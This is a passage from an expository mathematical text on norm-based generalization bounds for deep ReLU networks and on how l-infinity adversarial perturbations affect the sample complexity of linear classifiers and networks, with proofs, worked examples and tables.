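Golowich and colleagues accept a factor of 2 per layer, but arrange for the factors to multiply inside a logarithm. Let S be the largest signed sum Σᵢσᵢf(xᵢ) over the class, so that Rad(F) is the mean of S divided by n. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality gives

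E S ≤ (1/λ) ln E exp(λS).

The next step is to peel the layers inside the exponential. The reduction to one neuron works as before, because the exponential is an increasing function. The inequality exp(|z|) ≤ exp(z) + exp(−z) then removes the absolute value. The random signs are symmetric, so the two terms have the same expected supremum, which produces the factor of 2. Once the absolute value is gone, a version of the contraction inequality for increasing convex functions removes the ReLU without adding another factor.

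The factor of 2 now stands in front of the exponential instead of multiplying S. When all the layers are gone (and after rounding L−1 factors up to L),

E S ≤ (1/λ) ln( 2^L · E exp(λZ) ) = (L ln 2)/λ + (1/λ) ln E exp(λZ),

where Z = P·‖Σᵢσᵢxᵢ‖₂ is the length of the random walk times the norm product.

The mean of Z is at most PB√n, as in the linear case. Flipping one sign changes Z by at most 2PB, so Z rarely strays far from its mean, and the last term is at most PB√n + λP²B²n/2. It remains to choose λ. A large λ makes the cost of the layers, (L ln 2)/λ, small, but it also gives more weight to the rare long walks. The two costs balance at λ = √(2L ln 2)/(PB√n). Dividing by n gives the theorem:

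Rad(F) ≤ (√(2 ln 2 · L) + 1) · PB/√n.

The exponential dependence on depth has become a square root, at least outside P:

| Depth L | Factor from plain peeling, 2^(L−1) | Factor in the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 512 | 4.7 |
| 50 | about 560 trillion | 9.3 |

The inverse of a function that grows even faster than the exponential would shrink 2^L more, but such a function is difficult to use because the proof also has to control its average over the random walk.

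For the toy network from the previous section, the Frobenius norms are 5, 5 and 2, so their product P is 50. With B = 10 and n = 50,000, PB/√n is about 2.24, and the complexity of the scores is at most 3.04 × 2.24 = 6.8. Dividing by the margin threshold γ = 10 gives a complexity of 0.68 for the loss class. The standard bound doubles this to 1.36, which is still vacuous because it exceeds 1.

But this figure includes all the constants, and the 2017 bound came to roughly 7,000 with them. The new term falls below 1 with about 92,000 examples instead of 20 trillion. If the training examples had margins as large as γ = 20, it would fall to 0.68. Even with the old factor of 4, the term would be only 1.79, so most of the gain at this depth comes from the peeling proof's small constants.

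As in 2017, a grid of possible norm limits extends the theorem to norms measured after training. *Bound to Disagree* lists the need for bounded inputs as a reason we can't compute this bound in some settings. That objection applies to the version with B, but the sharper version replaces B√n with ‖X‖, which we can calculate from the training inputs.

A more serious weakness is that the bound multiplies Frobenius norms, whereas the 2017 bound multiplies spectral norms and accounts for the difference in a sum over layers. For ten layers shaped like the 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix, the 2017 spectral complexity is about 32,000. The Frobenius norm of each layer is about 32, so their product P is 10¹⁵. For matrices like these, P still depends on the width, because each layer contributes a factor of the width's square root.

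### A version that measures inputs coordinate by coordinate

The same method works for other norms. In their second theorem, Golowich and colleagues limit the ℓ1 norm of each neuron's incoming weights. Let K be the product of these limits over the layers, and suppose that every coordinate of every input lies between −a and a. Then

Rad(F) ≤ 2aK · √(L + 1 + ln d) / √n.

The peeling again leaves a random walk, but the bound now depends on the walk's largest coordinate, as it does for linear functions with an ℓ1 limit. The proof bounds the exponential of the largest of the d coordinates by the sum of the exponentials of all d. This multiplies the 2^L inside the logarithm by d, which adds ln d.

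The input dimension therefore has very little effect. For a three-layer network, √(L + 1 + ln d) is about 3.5 for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels and about 4.0 for images of 224 by 224. The largest possible Euclidean length of the image rises from 55 to 388 between those two sizes.

This will matter for ℓ∞ attacks because an attack of size ε = 8/255 raises the limit on each coordinate only from 1 to about 1.03, regardless of the number of coordinates. However, the theorem doesn't cover attacks, and its proof doesn't carry over to them directly.

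The restriction on the weights is also stronger. A neuron with 3,072 equal weights and a weight vector of length 1 has an ℓ1 norm of about 55, so K can reintroduce a factor of √d. The theorem gives tighter bounds for networks in which each neuron relies on only a few of its inputs.

Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, state the theorem with √2 in place of 2 and add a lower bound for ReLU networks. The complexity is at least Ks/(2√2·√n), where s is the largest root mean square of any input coordinate. As with the 2017 lower bound, this holds because the class contains linear functions, here multiples of a single input coordinate. With s = a = 1, the upper and lower bounds for the small colour images differ by a factor of about 14. The lower bound shows that the norm product K is necessary but leaves open whether the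 √L is.

For inputs with a single coordinate, the complexity does not depend on depth. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2026) shows that, with this kind of limit on the weights, every function a ReLU network of any depth computes is, up to a fixed multiple, one that a network with one hidden layer can compute. With more than one coordinate, a third layer adds new functions, and we know little about what further layers add.

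Nakhleh and Nowak also extend the theorem to activations without the ReLU's scaling property, such as GELU, a smoothed ReLU common in language models. The bound for these activations includes extra logarithmic terms. GELU's steepest slope is slightly above 1, so its bound also includes a factor exponential in L, though with a base only slightly above 1.

### From √L to no depth at all

The dependence on depth can disappear under an additional assumption. Golowich and colleagues start from an example without ReLUs, in which every weight matrix is diagonal and has Frobenius norm at most 1. The network then multiplies each input coordinate by the product of the corresponding diagonal entries. If each layer splits its weight evenly between two coordinates, every entry is 1/√2, and after 20 layers both coordinates have shrunk by a factor of about 1,000. To keep its output from being close to zero,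 such a deep network has to put almost all its weight on the same coordinate in nearly every layer. The matrices in those layers must then be close to rank one, where a rank-one matrix maps every input onto a single line.

The general argument assumes that the layers' Frobenius norms multiply to at most P and their spectral norms to at least Γ. The second condition excludes only trivial networks, since a network with a smaller product of spectral norms can't produce an output larger than BΓ. In every layer the Frobenius norm is at least as large as the spectral norm, and the two are equal only for a matrix of rank one. The ratios of Frobenius to spectral norm multiply to at most P/Γ, so at least one of the first r layers has a ratio of at most (P/Γ)^(1/r), which is close to 1 for large r.

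Replacing that layer with the nearest rank-one matrix changes the output by at most a fraction

√( (P/Γ)^(2/r) − 1 )

of the largest output that the spectral norms allow. With P/Γ = 100, this is 45% for r = 50, and it only falls to 10% at about r = 930.

After the replacement, everything that the later layers receive from the input passes through a single number. The network has become a shallower network with one output, followed by a function of one variable. (The last layer of a network with a single output always has rank one. The point is to find such a layer early.)

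The function of one variable adds little complexity, even if it comes from hundreds of layers. The norm limits make it Lipschitz, and there aren't many Lipschitz functions of one variable that differ noticeably from each other. We can approximate any of them by recording whether it goes up, goes down or stays level at each step along a grid. With k steps there are at most 3^k records, so the logarithm of the covering number grows at most linearly in k. The proof can therefore allow every Lipschitz function in this position, regardless of how many layers produced it.

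What remains is to choose r. The shallower network has a complexity proportional to √(r/n), and the error of the replacement is proportional to √(ln(P/Γ)/r). The two are about equal when r is near √n, and both are then of order n^(−1/4). The final bound on the complexity with the loss applied is proportional to

(PB/γ) · min{ (ln n)^(3/4) · √(ln(P/Γ)) / n^(1/4), √(L/n) }.

The first option contains neither L nor h, but it falls much more slowly as n grows. Halving it takes about 16 times as many examples, compared with 4 times for the second. With 50,000 examples and ln(P/Γ) = 1, it is the smaller of the two only for networks with more than about 8,000 layers, ignoring constants. The same method removes the depth from the 2017 bound, but the rate worsens to n^(−1/8) when the controlled norms are Frobenius norms.

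The result matters mainly as a proof that size-independent bounds exist. Golowich and colleagues call the assumption of a bounded norm product quite restrictive in practice. If each of the L layers has a Frobenius norm of at least 2, the product P is at least 2^L, and the bound again depends exponentially on depth.

### Why spectral norms alone are not enough

The Frobenius norm causes most of these problems, so it would be better to control only the spectral norms. Golowich and colleagues prove that this can't work in general. If sᵢ now denotes a limit on the spectral norm of layer i, there are inputs of length B and a (1/γ)-Lipschitz loss for which the complexity of the loss class is at least a constant times

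√h · B s₁s₂⋯s_L / (γ√n).

The construction places each input on one of h coordinate axes, with about n/h inputs per axis. The first layer is a diagonal matrix with a separate weight for each axis. The random signs on one axis typically add up to about ±√(n/h), and the weight for that axis can be on when the sum is positive and off when it is negative. Over h axes the gains add up to about h·√(n/h) = √(hn), compared with √n for a single weight.

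A spectral-norm limit restricts only the largest weight, so all h weights can have their full size. Under a Frobenius limit, each weight would have to shrink to 1/√h of that size, which exactly cancels the advantage of having h weights. The lower bound for Frobenius norms is therefore of order PB/(γ√n), which matches the first theorem except for the factor √L.

There are limits to what this rules out. Beyond one layer, the construction uses an activation that outputs the largest coordinate of its input, instead of acting on each coordinate separately as the ReLU does. The inputs are chosen to be difficult, whereas the 2017 lower bound holds for any inputs. The loss is the score divided by γ, so the result doesn't automatically extend to the ramp loss, which has flat parts. The inputs have h coordinates, so the factor √h in this example, which appears without any attack, is also a factor of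 √d.

Treating the network as an arbitrary Lipschitz function of its input still gives a bound from spectral norms alone. This bound depends on depth and width only through those norms, but it shrinks at a rate of n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples and d is the input dimension. With d = 3,072 and n = 50,000, n^(−1/d) is about 0.996, so even 50,000 examples barely reduce the bound.

### Combining the two norms

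Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, improves the first theorem by using limits on both norms. Let q_k be the product of the spectral limits of the first k layers divided by the product of their Frobenius limits, with q₀ = 1. Then

Rad(F) ≤ 15 · (PB/√n) · √(q₀ + q₁ + … + q_{L−1}).

No q_k exceeds 1, so the sum is at most L, and the bound is never worse than the original apart from constants. If each layer's spectral limit is at most half its Frobenius limit, the sum stays below 2 at any depth. This removes the explicit dependence on depth while keeping the n^(−1/2) rate, whereas the rank-one argument gives a slower rate.

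The proof peels the layers in blocks and chooses a new λ for each block. Flipping one random sign changes the signed sum of a partial network's outputs by at most twice that network's largest output, and the spectral norms bound this output. When the spectral norms are much smaller than the Frobenius norms, the sum fluctuates less, so the proof can use a larger λ and the next block adds less to the bound. The original proof is the special case of a single block.

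In the toy network the q's are 1, 0.4 and 0.16, so the factor in front of PB/√n is about 18.7, compared with 3.04 in the original theorem. With the same ratio of 0.4 in every layer, the new bound is smaller only after about 240 layers. It also doesn't help with the network that has one neuron per layer, because every q_k is 1 there and the factor √L remains, although we know depth makes no difference.

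*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a bound that has no explicit dependence on the depth L and replaces the width with the effective rank of each layer, roughly the number of directions that account for most of the layer's activity. This bound can be exponentially sharper than a typical bound based on a product of spectral norms.

### Measuring the distance from initialization

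The 2017 theorem can use each matrix's distance from a reference such as the random initialization, but the 2018 theorems use its distance from zero. This is a disadvantage because a large random matrix has a large Frobenius norm before training, and training may change it only slightly.

Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, studied what happens when we limit only the Frobenius distance from a starting matrix W₀. They consider functions f(Wx), where f is a fixed Lipschitz function that may combine all the coordinates of Wx. If W were a single row, the starting point would make no difference, since moving a ball doesn't change its size. With a full matrix, the result depends on W₀:

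- If W₀ = 0, a finite number of examples is enough whatever the size of the matrix, but that number grows exponentially with the square of the norm limit divided by the desired accuracy.
- If W₀ is not zero, there may be no finite number at all, even when its spectral norm is very small.

For the second result, they choose W₀ so that W₀xᵢ encodes the index i of the example. A small change to the matrix adds a code for the list of all labels. The function f decodes both and returns the i-th label on the list. As the change varies, the class produces every possible labelling of any number of examples.

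An ordinary activation can't look up entries in a list, because it acts on one coordinate at a time. For networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, Magen and Shamir do prove a bound that is independent of size and grows only polynomially with the norms. The ReLU is not smooth, and they leave open whether smoothness is necessary. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the Frobenius distance with a smaller quantity based on the path norm, which multiplies the weights along each path through the network and sums the products.

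For deep ReLU networks near their initialization, earlier analyses usually had a factor exponential in the depth L. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) gives a complexity bound without explicit dependence on L, but it is still unknown whether a similar bound holds for networks of moderate width.

The result for W₀ = 0 also gives a bound for deep networks in which only the first layer needs a limit on its Frobenius norm, while every later layer needs just a limit on its spectral norm. This doesn't contradict the lower bound above, which applies when the first layer's Frobenius norm is unlimited. Let Λ be the product of these norms and the input length. The theorem requires about (Λ/t)^(cΛ²/t²) examples to reduce the complexity to t, where c is an unspecified constant. For Λ/t = 10 this is 10^(100c), so the bound is only of theoretical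 interest.

The negative result for W₀ ≠ 0 still holds when f is a convex loss applied to a linear predictor with several outputs, so no uniform guarantee can be independent of the matrix's size. Yet stochastic gradient descent, which updates the matrix after each example, can learn these predictors from a number of examples that doesn't depend on that size. For inputs of length at most 1, its expected loss exceeds the best in the class by at most the distance limit times the Lipschitz constant, divided by √n. In this case, the complexity of the class is a poor predictor of how well the training algorithm performs.

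## 2018: how an ℓ∞ attack adds a dimension term for linear classifiers

None of the bounds so far accounts for an attack. Two groups independently extended them in 2018, both starting with linear classifiers. Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, concluded that an attack has only a limited effect on generalization, while Yin and colleagues concluded that it adds an unavoidable dependence on the input dimension. The two groups' upper bounds are nearly the same, but they hold different norms of the weights fixed, and only Yin and colleagues prove a lower bound.

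### The worst perturbation

For a linear classifier, we can write down the best attack exactly. With score ⟨w, x⟩ and label y equal to +1 or −1, the attacker wants to lower the margin y⟨w, x⟩. Moving coordinate j by ε in the right direction lowers it by ε|w_j|, and the attacker can do this to every coordinate at once. Therefore

min over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of y⟨w, x′⟩ = y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁.

For example, if w = (0.6, −0.8) and ε = 0.1, every margin falls by 0.14. For a small colour image with d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, and a weight vector of Euclidean length 1, every margin falls by 0.031 if only one weight is non-zero, but by 1.74 if all the weights have the same size.

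Khim and Loh describe this as a transformation that replaces each classifier with its worst-case version. The explicit formula also makes adversarial training easy for linear classifiers, because we don't have to search for attacks. With the hinge loss max(0, 1 − t), where t is the margin, we minimize the average of max(0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩ + ε‖w‖₁). This average is convex in w, so we can find its minimum.

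### The linear theorem

Let F be the class of linear functions with ‖w‖_p ≤ W, let F̃ be the class of their worst-case margins, and let 1/p + 1/q = 1. Yin and colleagues prove that, for some constant c between 0 and 1,

max{ Rad(F), cεW d^(1/q)/√n } ≤ Rad(F̃) ≤ Rad(F) + εW d^(1/q)/√n.

Both complexities are of the margins, before any loss is applied. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020), which also covers other kinds of attack, halves the added term in the upper bound and shows that c can be 1/(2√2), or about 0.35. The proof below is from that paper.

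Write u = Σᵢ σᵢyᵢxᵢ and v = Σᵢ σᵢ. The signed sum of the worst-case margins is then ⟨w, u⟩ − εv‖w‖₁, so

n · Rad(F̃) = E sup over ‖w‖_p ≤ W of [ ⟨w, u⟩ − εv‖w‖₁ ].

For the upper bound, we take the supremum of each term separately. The first supremum has expectation n · Rad(F), because multiplying random signs by fixed labels doesn't change their distribution. The second term is largest at w = 0 when v is positive, and where ‖w‖₁ is largest when v is negative. The maximum of ‖w‖₁ is W d^(1/q), reached when all the weights have the same size. Since v is equally likely to have either sign, the second supremum has expectation ½εW d^(1/q) · E|v|. The mean square of v is n, so E|v| is at most √n, and dividing by n gives an added term of at most εW d^(1/q)/(2√n).

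The lower bound uses two symmetries. Flipping all the random signs reverses both u and v without changing their joint distribution. Replacing w with −w reverses ⟨w, u⟩ but leaves ‖w‖₁ alone. So all four expressions

±⟨w, u⟩ ± εv‖w‖₁

have the same expected supremum, n · Rad(F̃). The average of two suprema is at least the supremum of the average, so we can average any two of these expressions to get a lower bound:

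- Averaging ⟨w, u⟩ − εv‖w‖₁ and ⟨w, u⟩ + εv‖w‖₁ leaves ⟨w, u⟩, so Rad(F̃) is at least Rad(F).
- Averaging ⟨w, u⟩ + εv‖w‖₁ and −⟨w, u⟩ + εv‖w‖₁ leaves εv‖w‖₁, whose expected supremum is again ½εW d^(1/q) · E|v|. By Khintchine's inequality E|v| is at least √(n/2), so Rad(F̃) is at least εW d^(1/q)/(2√2·√n).

Yin and colleagues' own proof of the lower bound treats an upper bound on the supremum as an equality, but the supremum can be smaller than that bound when εv is larger than some |u_j|. The symmetry argument avoids this step, so the theorem is still correct.

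The size of the added term depends on which norm we limit. The last column uses the constant from Yin and colleagues, with d = 3,072, ε = 8/255, n = 10,000 and W = 1:

| Limit on the weights | Dimension factor d^(1/q) | εW d^(1/q)/√n |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 norm (p = 1) | 1 | 0.0003 |
| ℓ2 norm (p = 2) | √d | 0.017 |
| ℓ∞ norm (p = ∞) | d | 0.96 |

With the sharper constant, the attack adds at most 0.0087 to the complexity in the ℓ2 case, which is the one to compare with the earlier bounds. If the colour values of an image have a root mean square of 0.5, its Euclidean length is about 28 and the complexity without an attack is between 0.20 and 0.28, so the attack raises it by less than 5%. This percentage stays the same for larger images because their length also grows like √d. For ordinary images, the dimension term therefore can't explain robust gaps of 20 to 50 percentage points.

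### When an ℓ1 limit helps

Khim and Loh avoid an explicit d by limiting two norms at once. If ‖w‖₂ ≤ M₂, ‖w‖₁ ≤ M₁ and every input has length at most B, their bound for an ℓ∞ attack is

Rad(F̃) ≤ M₂B/√n + εM₁/(2√n).

They read this as an additional term of order 1/√n, which is right if M₁ stays fixed as d grows. If we know only M₂, then M₁ can be as large as M₂√d, which brings back the √d factor from Yin and colleagues.

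Whether an ℓ1 or an ℓ2 limit describes the classifiers better depends on the weights the task needs. A vector with k non-zero weights of equal size has an ℓ1 norm √k times its Euclidean norm, so the limit ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 reduces the Euclidean norm only a little if good classifiers are nearly sparse. If they are dense, the limit reduces it to 1/√d, which is 0.018 for d = 3,072. All the margins then shrink by a factor of 55, and the margin threshold γ has to shrink with them. Since the bound divides the complexity by γ, the attack term is then as large as it was under the ℓ2 limit.

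With K classes, each with its own weight vector, the attacker can lower the margin between classes y and y′ by ε‖w_y − w_y′‖₁. The attack term in Yin and colleagues' bound is then 2K^(3/2) · εW d^(1/q)/(γ√n). For ten classes, γ = 1 and the ℓ2 limit above, this term is about 1.1, which makes the bound vacuous. Khim and Loh's attack term, 4K · εM₁/(γ√n), grows more slowly with K, but under their loss the attacker can choose a different perturbation for each class's score. Neither paper proves a matching lower bound for more than two classes.

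### An offset that every example shares

The lower bound shows that the dimension term is unavoidable in the complexity of the margins. Yin and colleagues infer from this that uniform convergence is at least as hard under attack as without one, but the inference doesn't hold for a bounded loss.

Suppose all colour values lie between 0 and 1 and the attacker has ε = 1. The attacker can turn every image black, which gives every linear classifier a score of 0 and a ramp loss of 1. The training loss and the expected loss are then both 1, so the robust gap is zero for the whole class. Yet the lower bound on the complexity of the margins is 0.20 for d = 3,072, n = 10,000 and W = 1, and it keeps growing with ε.

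The attack subtracts the same number, ε‖w‖₁, from the margin of every example. For a fixed w, this lowers the expected margin and the average margin over the training set by the same amount, so the difference between them is the same with and without an attack.

Rademacher complexity still counts the offset because random signs rarely sum to zero. With n = 10,000, the absolute value of their sum averages about 80. A class of constant functions with values between −1.74 and 0 therefore has a complexity of about 0.007, even though none of its functions has any gap between training and test data. That is almost the entire attack term in the ℓ2 case, which lies between 0.006 and 0.009. For this reason, the general lower bound on the gap in terms of complexity subtracts a correction of order 1/√n. The correction is proportional to the size of the functions, which here can reach εW√d.

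### Splitting the class into shells

The offset doesn't simply cancel once we apply a bounded loss, because the ramp is not a straight line. We can still check how much it adds to the bound with a calculation that is not from either 2018 paper. It needs only the standard bound, contraction and a grid like those earlier proofs used for unknown norms.

Take the ramp loss with threshold γ, weights with ‖w‖₂ ≤ W, and inputs of length at most B. The offset ε‖w‖₁ lies between 0 and εW√d. We divide the class into shells, where shell k contains the weight vectors with

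kγ ≤ ε‖w‖₁ < (k + 1)γ.

Each shell has width γ/ε in the ℓ1 norm. There are at most N = ⌊εW√d/γ⌋ + 1 of them, and we fix them before seeing the data.

Within shell k, write the offset as kγ + s, where s is between 0 and γ. The signed sum of the worst-case margins becomes

⟨w, u⟩ − kγv − sv.

The middle term is the same for every w in the shell, and it averages to zero because the signs do. The expected supremum of ⟨w, u⟩ is at most WB√n, as it was without an attack. The last term contributes at most ½γ√n, by the argument used for the upper bound above. The complexity of the margins in one shell is therefore at most (WB + γ/2)/√n, which contains no d. Contraction divides this by γ, so the complexity of the losses is at most (WB/γ + ½)/√n.

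We now apply the standard bound to each shell with failure probability δ/N. With probability at least 1 − δ, all N bounds hold together, so every w in the class satisfies

robust error ≤ (fraction of training examples with worst-case margin at most γ) + 2WB/(γ√n) + 1/√n + 3√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n).

The robust error is the probability that some allowed perturbation causes a wrong prediction. The dimension appears only in N, which grows like √d and is inside a logarithm, so its contribution to the gap is of order √(log d / n). The same argument works for any bounded Lipschitz loss that does not increase with the margin.

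The next table compares how much the attack adds to the bound under the two methods, with W = γ = 1, ε = 8/255, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The linear theorem uses the sharper constant.

| Input dimension d | Shells | Added by the linear theorem | Added by the shell bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 2 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| 150,528 (224 × 224 colour image) | 13 | 0.12 | 0.022 |
| 10 million | 100 | 0.99 | 0.030 |

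For the ramp loss, we can remove d. No margin can exceed WB before the attack, so if ε‖w‖₁ ≥ WB, every worst-case margin is zero or negative. The ramp loss is then 1 on every input, and the gap is zero. So we only need shells for offsets below WB, of which there are at most about WB/γ + 1. With B = 10 in the example, the attack adds at most about 0.021 in any dimension.

The dimension can still make robust learning harder by increasing the training term. A dense classifier of length 1 passes the test on a 224 by 224 image only if its ordinary margin exceeds 12.2 + γ. If no such classifier does well on the training set, the training term is large, and so is the bound. Deep networks have instead shown a small training error and a large generalization gap.

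A small γ can also reintroduce a dependence on the dimension. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) proves the closest published equivalent of the shell bound. It assumes that some linear classifier is correct on all the data under attacks of size r + γ, which leaves a margin of γ against attacks of size r. Under this assumption, one of the paper's algorithms has an expected robust error of order Δ²/(γ²n) against attacks of size r, where Δ is the diameter of the input space. This rate doesn't depend on d. It falls faster with n than the shell bound because it assumes perfectly separable data, whereas the shell bound allows errors and holds for every classifier in the class.

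The opposite holds if we know only that some classifier is perfect at radius r, and not at any larger radius. For every learning algorithm, there is then a distribution on which the expected robust error is at least of order d/n. Ordinary learning remains easy on these distributions. Their Euclidean margin is large relative to their diameter, so the maximum-margin classifier has an expected ordinary error of order 1/n. Robust learning is harder because it requires finding the exact direction that keeps every point at least distance r from the decision boundary, and this takes enough examples close to that limit.

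This doesn't contradict the shell bound, because when the worst-case margins are barely positive, a useful γ has to be tiny, and 2WB/(γ√n) is then too large to guarantee anything. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that Yin and colleagues' theorem isn't a lower bound on the number of examples a learner needs.

### Two Gaussians that need √d examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved such a lower bound in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. In their main example, inputs with label y come from a d-dimensional Gaussian distribution with mean yθ and standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The vector θ has length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size, while σ is a small constant times d^(1/4). In high dimensions, any single coordinate gives little information about the class, but all of them together separate the classes well.

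Without an attack, one training example (x, y) is enough to learn a linear classifier, with weights w = yx, whose error is at most 1% with high probability. On a new example, the useful part of its score is about d, and the noise is about σ²√d, a small fraction of d.

This classifier is fragile because its weights are mostly noise of size σ, so the worst perturbation shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁, or about εσd. This exceeds the useful part of the score once ε is larger than about 1/σ, which is of order d^(−1/4). Averaging yᵢxᵢ over n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n, which makes the classifier robust when n is at least of order ε²σ², or ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove this for ε up to 1/4.

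They also prove that no other method can do much better. Suppose the entries of θ are independent standard Gaussians. After n examples, the best estimate of θ has entries of typical size √(n/(σ² + n)). If n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, all d entries are likely to be smaller than ε. The attacker can then subtract the estimate from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Given the training data, both classes now have the same distribution, so any classifier has an expected error close to one half, no matter how much computation is used.

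An attack can therefore raise the number of examples needed from 1 to roughly √d, which is consistent with the shell bound. The inputs in this example have length B of about σ√d, which is of order d^(3/4). The best classifier of length 1 has a typical margin of √d, and the attack lowers it by at most a constant fraction if ε is at most 1/4. The ratio B/γ is therefore of order d^(1/4), so the main term 2B/(γ√n) is small only when n is well above √d. With or without an attack, the bound gives a sample size of about √d, which is far more than ordinary learning needs but only slightly more than robust learning needs.

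The result also depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues studied another distribution in which each coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with a class pattern slightly more than half the time. One training example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers again need about √d examples to be robust, up to logarithms. But rounding each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes every attack with ε < 1. A linear classifier trained on one example and applied after rounding is therefore robust, so the extra √d factor arises here because the classifier is restricted to be linear.

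Schmidt and colleagues tested these ideas by training networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers. The networks needed significantly more examples to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it without an attack. On SVHN, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. A fixed thresholding layer, which imitates the rounding, greatly reduced the number of examples needed on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. The experiments support the claim that robustness needs more data, but they didn't vary the input dimension.

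### The VC dimension does not rise

Schmidt and colleagues left open how many examples robust learning needs when we assume nothing about the distribution. *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) answered this for linear classifiers. It defines an adversarial VC dimension, in which an example counts as wrong whenever the attacker can make the classifier mislabel it. For linear classifiers with a bias term in d dimensions, the adversarial VC dimension under any attack with a limited ℓp norm is d + 1, the same as the ordinary VC dimension.

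The proof also relies on the shared offset. If each classifier is scaled so that ‖w‖₁ = 1, the right scaling for an ℓ∞ attack, then an example is robustly correct exactly when its margin exceeds ε. The margins on m examples are linear in the weights and the bias, so the possible lists of margins lie in a subspace of dimension at most d + 1. If m is larger than d + 1, some non-zero vector a is orthogonal to this subspace, and we can choose its sign so that its entries sum to at least zero.

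Suppose a classifier is robustly correct exactly on the examples where a has a positive entry. Then subtracting ε from each of its margins gives a list that has a positive inner product with a. But the margins have inner product zero with a, and subtracting ε from all of them can't make the inner product positive. So no classifier produces this pattern of errors, and the class can't produce every pattern on more than d + 1 examples.

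This is compatible with the linear theorem because the VC bound already depends on the dimension without an attack. For d = 3,072 and n = 10,000, √((d + 1)/n) is about 0.55, while the attack term of Yin and colleagues is 0.017. That term equals εW√(d/n), so it scales with d and n as the VC bound does, but with a much smaller coefficient. It is noticeable only beside a norm-based bound, which needn't contain d. The √d examples in the Gaussian problem are also far fewer than the number of order d that the VC bound allows.

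Yin and colleagues object that an unchanged VC dimension can't explain why robust generalization is harder in practice. Cullina and colleagues show that the result is special to linear classifiers. Take the functions that label one point of a d-dimensional integer grid +1 and all other points −1. Their VC dimension is 1, because none labels two points +1. Under an ℓ∞ attack of size 1, each function becomes unreliable on a cube of points around the point it labels +1. We can choose d examples so that, for every subset of them, one of these cubes contains that subset and misses the rest, so the adversarial VC dimension is at least d. Cullina and colleagues left the adversarial VC dimension of neural networks as an open question.

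## 2019: the lower bound for neural networks and the ℓ1 remedy

The linear theorem leaves open whether the dimension term remains for neural networks. In a 2019 ICML paper, Yin and colleagues proved that it does, at least in the complexity of the margins. They also suggested limiting the ℓ1 norm of the first layer's weights to keep the dimension out of the upper bound.

### The theorem and its proof

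The class F̃ contains the worst-case margins, before any loss is applied, of single-output ReLU networks whose layers' spectral norms multiply to at most r.

Yin and colleagues prove that there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every training sample,

Rad(F̃) ≥ c·r·( ‖X‖/n + ε√(d/n) ).

If every input has length B, the right-hand side equals c·r·(B + ε√d)/√n. This is the 2017 lower bound with B replaced by B + ε√d, and no attacked input can be longer than B + ε√d. Later upper bounds for deep networks have a similar form. *Bridging the Gap* (2024), for example, replaces the length of the original inputs in the standard bound with the length of the attacked inputs.

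The proof uses the 2017 construction, which shows that the network class contains every linear function with weight norm up to r/2, as long as each hidden layer has at least two neurons. A worst-case margin depends only on the function, not on the weights that compute it, so F̃ contains the worst-case margins of all these linear functions. The supremum over a larger class can't be smaller, so the linear theorem with W = r/2 gives the result.

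With the sharper constants of Awasthi and colleagues, the same argument shows that

Rad(F̃) ≥ max{ 0.35·rB/√n, 0.18·rε√(d/n) }.

For the three-layer toy network, with r = 8, B = 10 and n = 50,000, the first term is about 0.13. The second term is about 0.011 for small colour images and ε = 8/255. The second term exceeds the first only when ε√d is greater than 2B, meaning the perturbation is more than twice as long as the input. If B stays fixed, this happens once d is large enough. But if the inputs are images whose colour values have a root mean square of 0.5, B is 0.5√d, so ε would have to exceed 1, the full range from black to white.

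### Putting both bounds on the same class

Yin and colleagues compare their theorem with the 2017 upper bound, which they restate for the scores of a network without an attack:

Rad(F) ≤ 4/n^(3/2) + 26 ln(n) ln(2h) · ‖X‖R/n,

where R is the spectral complexity. The input dimension enters only through h, inside a logarithm. They conclude that an attack turns a logarithmic dependence on the dimension into a dependence on √d.

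However, the upper bound applies to networks with limits on both the spectral norm and the (2,1) norm of each layer, while the lower bound applies to networks with a limit only on the product of the spectral norms. The second class is larger and might be more complex even without an attack. Golowich and colleagues had shown that spectral limits alone can allow a factor of √h, although with a different activation. So the √d could in principle come from the missing (2,1) limits rather than from the attack.

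We can rule this out by checking the (2,1) norms in Bartlett and colleagues' construction. It computes ⟨a, x⟩ from two first-layer neurons with weights a and −a, and every weight not listed here is zero.

| Layer | Non-zero weights | Spectral norm | (2,1) norm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | rows a and −a | √2·‖a‖₂ | 2‖a‖₂ | √2 |
| Each middle layer | 2 × 2 identity matrix | 1 | 2 | 2 |
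| Last | row (1, −1) | √2 | √2 | 1 |

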